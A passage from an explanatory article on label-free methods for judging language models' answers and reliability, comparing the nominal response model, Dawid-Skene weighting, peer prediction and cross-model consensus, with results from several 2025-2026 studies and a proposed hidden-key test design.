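| Question 2 | 10% / 50% | 40% / 45% | Trap | Correct option |

On question 2, the trap gets more votes than the correct answer in both groups, so no set of positive weights can make the correct answer win. But the odds of choosing the correct option over the trap rise from 0.2 to 0.9, and the NRM can detect that rise if enough models answered. Question 1 is the reverse case, because its trap becomes more popular among strong models. Neither rule is generally safer, and finding out which kind of question is more common on hard benchmarks would take data.

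### Nine small models and 1,560 questions

*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough recent test on language models. The researchers gave 1,560 questions (1,440 multiple-choice and 120 mathematics word problems) to nine models with up to about 3 billion parameters. They estimated a single reliability for each model from the unmarked answers to half of the questions, then used those reliabilities to weight the answers to the other half. They averaged the results over ten such splits.

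They also compared using a single answer per model with using eight sampled answers per model, which show how often each model chose each option. The last two columns separate questions where the correct answer was the most popular from those where at least one model gave it but another answer was at least as popular.

| Method | Labels used | All questions | Correct answer most popular | Correct answer not most popular |
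|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | None | 63.0% | 100% | 6.2% |
| Equal weights, eight samples | None | 71.4% | 96.8% | 37.2% |
| Label-free weights, single answers | None | 72.3% | 94.0% | 45.3% |
| Label-fitted weights, single answers | To set weights | 73.0% | 95.9% | 43.9% |
| Best single model | To choose it | 75.0% | – | – |
| Label-fitted weights, eight samples | To set weights | 76.2% | 95.6% | 53.5% |
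| Label-free weights, eight samples | None | 76.9% | 95.7% | 55.5% |

The label-free weights did slightly better than the label-fitted ones, but the difference isn't significant once the analysis allows for refitting on different questions (the 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 2.0 points), so the two seem to have done about equally well.

Most of the lead over the best single model comes from the word problems, where the strongest model overall was mediocre and combining the models gained 20 points. On the two largest sets of questions, which made up three quarters of the benchmark, combining gained almost nothing. With single answers, the kind of data an ordinary NRM uses, the label-free method scored below the best model.

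Rozza and colleagues also ran two related label-free estimators of each model's accuracy. Both had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true accuracies, a side result that matters more to someone who wants a ranking. The main method ordered the models in much the same way. The nine models ranged from 24% to 75% accuracy, so they were much easier to rank than models with similar scores on a leaderboard. Both estimators overestimated every model's accuracy, by an average of 14 points for one and 10 for the other.

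Shared errors can produce this bias. Suppose two models are each right on 60% of four-option questions, independently of each other, but always pick the same distractor when both are wrong. They agree on 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of the questions. A method that assumes wrong answers are spread evenly across the distractors would need an accuracy of 70% for each model to fit that much agreement.

### When agreement identifies reliability

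Rozza and colleagues proved that ungraded answers can uniquely determine each model's reliability. The proof requires at least three options per question and at least three models whose reliability differs from chance. It also assumes that each model is equally reliable on every question, that a model's wrong answers are equally likely to be any of the incorrect options, and that models err independently given the question and its true answer. The set of options must be fixed in advance rather than inferred from the answers.

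No model has to be better than chance, which is surprising because the NRM's scale can always be reversed. Suppose three models are each right 40% of the time on four-option questions, and another three are each right 10% of the time. In both groups, any two models agree on 28% of the questions. But all three agree on 8.8% of the questions in the first group and 8.2% in the second, because correct answers to a question are all the same while wrong ones are spread over three options. With only two options, all wrong answers to a question are also the same, so models that are right 70% of the time produce the same agreement as models that are right 30% of the time.

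The proof recovers each reliability by dividing a measure of three-way agreement by a measure of two-way agreement. In practice the signal can be tiny. Using the three-way rate alone, separating 8.8% from 8.2% by two standard errors would take about 9,000 questions.

Real models violate the assumptions, and the best-fitting solution can then be very inaccurate. With one answer per model, Rozza and colleagues found, on every split, a second solution that fitted the data better than the one they reported. It gave the strongest models very low reliabilities, so their votes counted as evidence against an answer, and it was right about 9% of the time. EM reached this solution every time from a starting reliability of 0.3 but never from 0.6. The good result therefore depended on assuming at the start that models are usually right, which serves the same purpose as an anchor item in the NRM. With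 eight samples per model, they found no better-fitting alternative in 250 runs.

Pullin and colleagues build a similar assumption into their software. Its default prior is equivalent to about eight imaginary ratings per true category, with 60% of them correct. They use a prior partly because plain EM often estimates error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely believable.

An analyst can catch some bad solutions by checking how often the inferred answers match the most popular ones. Rozza and colleagues tried this on groups of three models, using a setting that gave a model's eight samples the combined weight of one answer. The fit collapsed in 58 of the 84 groups. On one split, the inferred answers matched the most popular ones 17% of the time in collapsed groups and 67% in the rest. But the check relies on popular answers usually being right, so an analyst using it would also reject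 a correct solution on questions where most models are wrong.

### A correction for shared errors that didn't help

When two of the nine models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 10 to 12 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent. This happened slightly more between models of different lineage than between models of the same lineage. Rozza and colleagues therefore added a second hidden variable to each question, a "lure" that could lead several models to the same wrong answer.

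With eight samples per model, the lure lowered accuracy by 0.6 points when the models in a lineage shared a lure and by 0.4 when the whole pool shared one. With single answers, it had almost no effect. One likely reason is that the answers alone don't show which popular option is the lure and which is true.

The method also gave its inferred answers probabilities that were far too high, averaging 99.1% when only 76.9% of the answers were correct. It treats each model's eight samples as independent evidence, then multiplies the evidence across nine models even though they share mistakes. Treating the eight samples as one piece of evidence reduced the average only to 91.7%. An evaluator who used these probabilities to pick out doubtful answers for an expert would find hardly any, and recalibrating them would require labels.

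### Scoring responses by what they reveal about other responses

Peer prediction scores a response by the information it carries about other responses, without inferring a true answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scored three Llama models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, using a much weaker Mistral model as the only expert. Larger models got higher scores across 85 domains, and the scores correlated positively with accuracy, but this was an easy test because the three models differ so much in size.

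Robertson combines peer prediction with item response theory, using a judge model that decides whether two responses share a source. If it answers "same" for 80% of the pairs that do and 50% of those that don't, the score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Averaging a system's scores against all the others on a task gives $s_{ij}$, which Robertson models as

$$s_{ij} \approx \theta_i - b_j$$

with $\theta_i$ the ability of system $i$ and $b_j$ the difficulty of task $j$. This is the Rasch model without its logistic curve. Under this formula, the gap between two systems should be the same on every task, and the raw scores came closer to that than scores put through a logistic transformation.

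Using about a third of the possible scores, Robertson got almost the same ranking of 30 systems as from the dense set (a rank correlation of 0.972). This shows that the method can work with fewer scores, but not that its rankings are accurate. Better evidence of accuracy comes from systems that Robertson knew to be faithful or deliberately degraded. A randomly chosen faithful system outscored a degraded one 97% of the time in summarization and 94% in translation, but only 65% in peer review, where chance would give 50%. The score does not directly measure correctness, so a system whose errors are informative about their source could score well.

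### What a unanimous panel is worth

The simplest method is to ask several different models and trust them when they agree. *LLMs as a Jury* tested panels of four models from different developers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the panel was unanimous on 85% and right on 99.5% of those. Unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro.

The paper calls the rate at which a whole panel agrees on one wrong answer the shared-error floor, and gives a formula for it:

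$$\text{floor} = s^M \times \mathrm{E}\bigl[(1-p)^M\bigr]$$

Here $M$ is the number of models, $p$ is the chance that any one of them answers a question correctly, and $s$ is the chance that a model that errs picks the most tempting wrong answer. Suppose four models are right 60% of the time and $s$ is 0.5. If all questions are equally hard, the floor is 0.16%. If difficulty varies enough to give the models' errors a correlation of 0.5, the floor rises to 1.2%. Adding models lowers the floor in this formula because each new model has its own chance of avoiding the most tempting wrong answer. It has no such chance on a question where every model that errs makes the same error.

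The measured floor was 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, 4.0% on OlympiadBench, 3.0% on GPQA and zero on two years of the AIME, a mathematics competition. The AIME result comes from 60 problems, too few to show that the AIME's floor is lower than GPQA's. The GPQA figure is just as uncertain, since it comes from about six wrong answers among about 26 unanimous ones.

According to the paper, a plain vote also doesn't beat the strongest panel member when the members differ greatly in accuracy. It is useful because it doesn't require knowing which member is strongest.

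### Why agreement tracked accuracy at 0.998

One result seems to suggest that consensus can replace the answer key. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) showed eye charts to four models and asked which way each letter E pointed. Each model ran in a fast mode and a thinking mode. Across the eight combinations of model and mode, agreement with the overall consensus had a correlation of 0.998 with accuracy. Gemini in fast mode, for example, matched the consensus 44.2% of the time and was right 43.0% of the time.

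If a consensus is right on every question, agreement with it equals accuracy, and the correlation is exactly 1. The 0.998 correlation therefore mainly shows that the most popular reading was usually correct on these charts. There were only six charts of Es, and on four of them every E pointed the same way, so the 50,420 judgments cover few distinct problems. Each combination also helped form the consensus it was compared with. Wasif and colleagues point out both this overlap and the dependence on a correct plurality.

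Their data also show why a model's agreement with itself is not a reliable measure of accuracy. Gemini in fast mode gave every E on a uniform chart the same direction in 96% of trials, but its accuracy was 43%.

Some studies don't compare the models' answers with the truth. In *Collective Reasoning Among LLMs*, Mousavi Davoudi, Shafiee Fard and Amiri-Margavi (2025) had four older models write and answer 100 probability questions. They counted a consensus as reliable if it matched the answer of the model that wrote the question. Without a verified key, this can't show whether the agreed answers were correct.

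### The methods side by side

| Method | Input | Assumption about errors | What it estimates | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRM without a key | Chosen options | Each option's relative appeal changes steadily with one ability | An ability per model, a slope and intercept per option | Too few models, a reversed scale, or strong models that share a wrong answer |
| Dawid–Skene, one reliability per model | Chosen options or samples | Models err independently and wrong answers scatter evenly | The true answers and a reliability per model | Shared errors, or a start that leads to the wrong solution |
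| Cultural consensus | Answers from one domain | People who don't know an answer guess independently | The group's answer key and a competence per person | No common key, or a popular misconception on a factual question |
| Peer prediction with IRT | A judge's decisions about pairs of responses | Poor responses carry less information about their source | An ability per system and a difficulty per task | Errors that are as informative as good answers |
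| Cross-model consensus | Final answers | Wrong answers scatter more than right ones | An answer and a level of agreement | A shared misconception, or one model far stronger than the rest |

### Hiding a key that exists

Hiding the answer key during the fit and then checking the results against it, as suggested earlier for the NRM, is also a fair way to compare these methods. This requires a benchmark with an expert-checked key and a large collection of models. All the methods should get the same input, because in the test by Rozza and colleagues, using samples instead of single answers raised accuracy more than fitting the weights with labels did.

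The answer key can influence results through small decisions, such as which starting values to use or when to stop training. Rozza and colleagues disclose that they chose the training length for one rival method after seeing its accuracy, which favored the rival. Each method should also get the same few anchor items, or none. If a method then returns a reversed ranking, the researcher should count it as a failure and not flip the ranking without saying so.

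The hidden key can be used to score each method in two ways. The first is how closely its ranking of the models matches their true accuracies, preferably among models of similar strength as well as over the whole range. The second is how many of its inferred answers are correct. The comparison should include majority vote and the best single model as baselines.

Both scores should be reported separately for questions the majority got right and questions it got wrong. Suppose method A always follows the majority, while method B is right on 95% of the questions that the majority gets right and on 30% of the others. If the majority is right on 80% of a benchmark, A scores 80% and B scores 82%, so they look interchangeable. On harder questions, where the majority is right only 20% of the time, A scores 20% and B scores 43%. Questions that no model answered correctly should form a third group,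 because no method that chooses among the models' answers can get them right.

Rozza and colleagues ran much of this test for inferred answers, but they did not include the NRM, and nine models would be too few for it. The 189 models that Fei and colleagues collected would be enough for four-option items. A researcher could also refit every method after removing the strongest models, one group at a time. Most of the remaining models would then be wrong on questions that were easy for the full collection, but the correct answers would still be known. This is closer to an unsolved problem than an ordinary benchmark is, although weak models may not go wrong on these questions in the same way that the best models go wrong on open problems.
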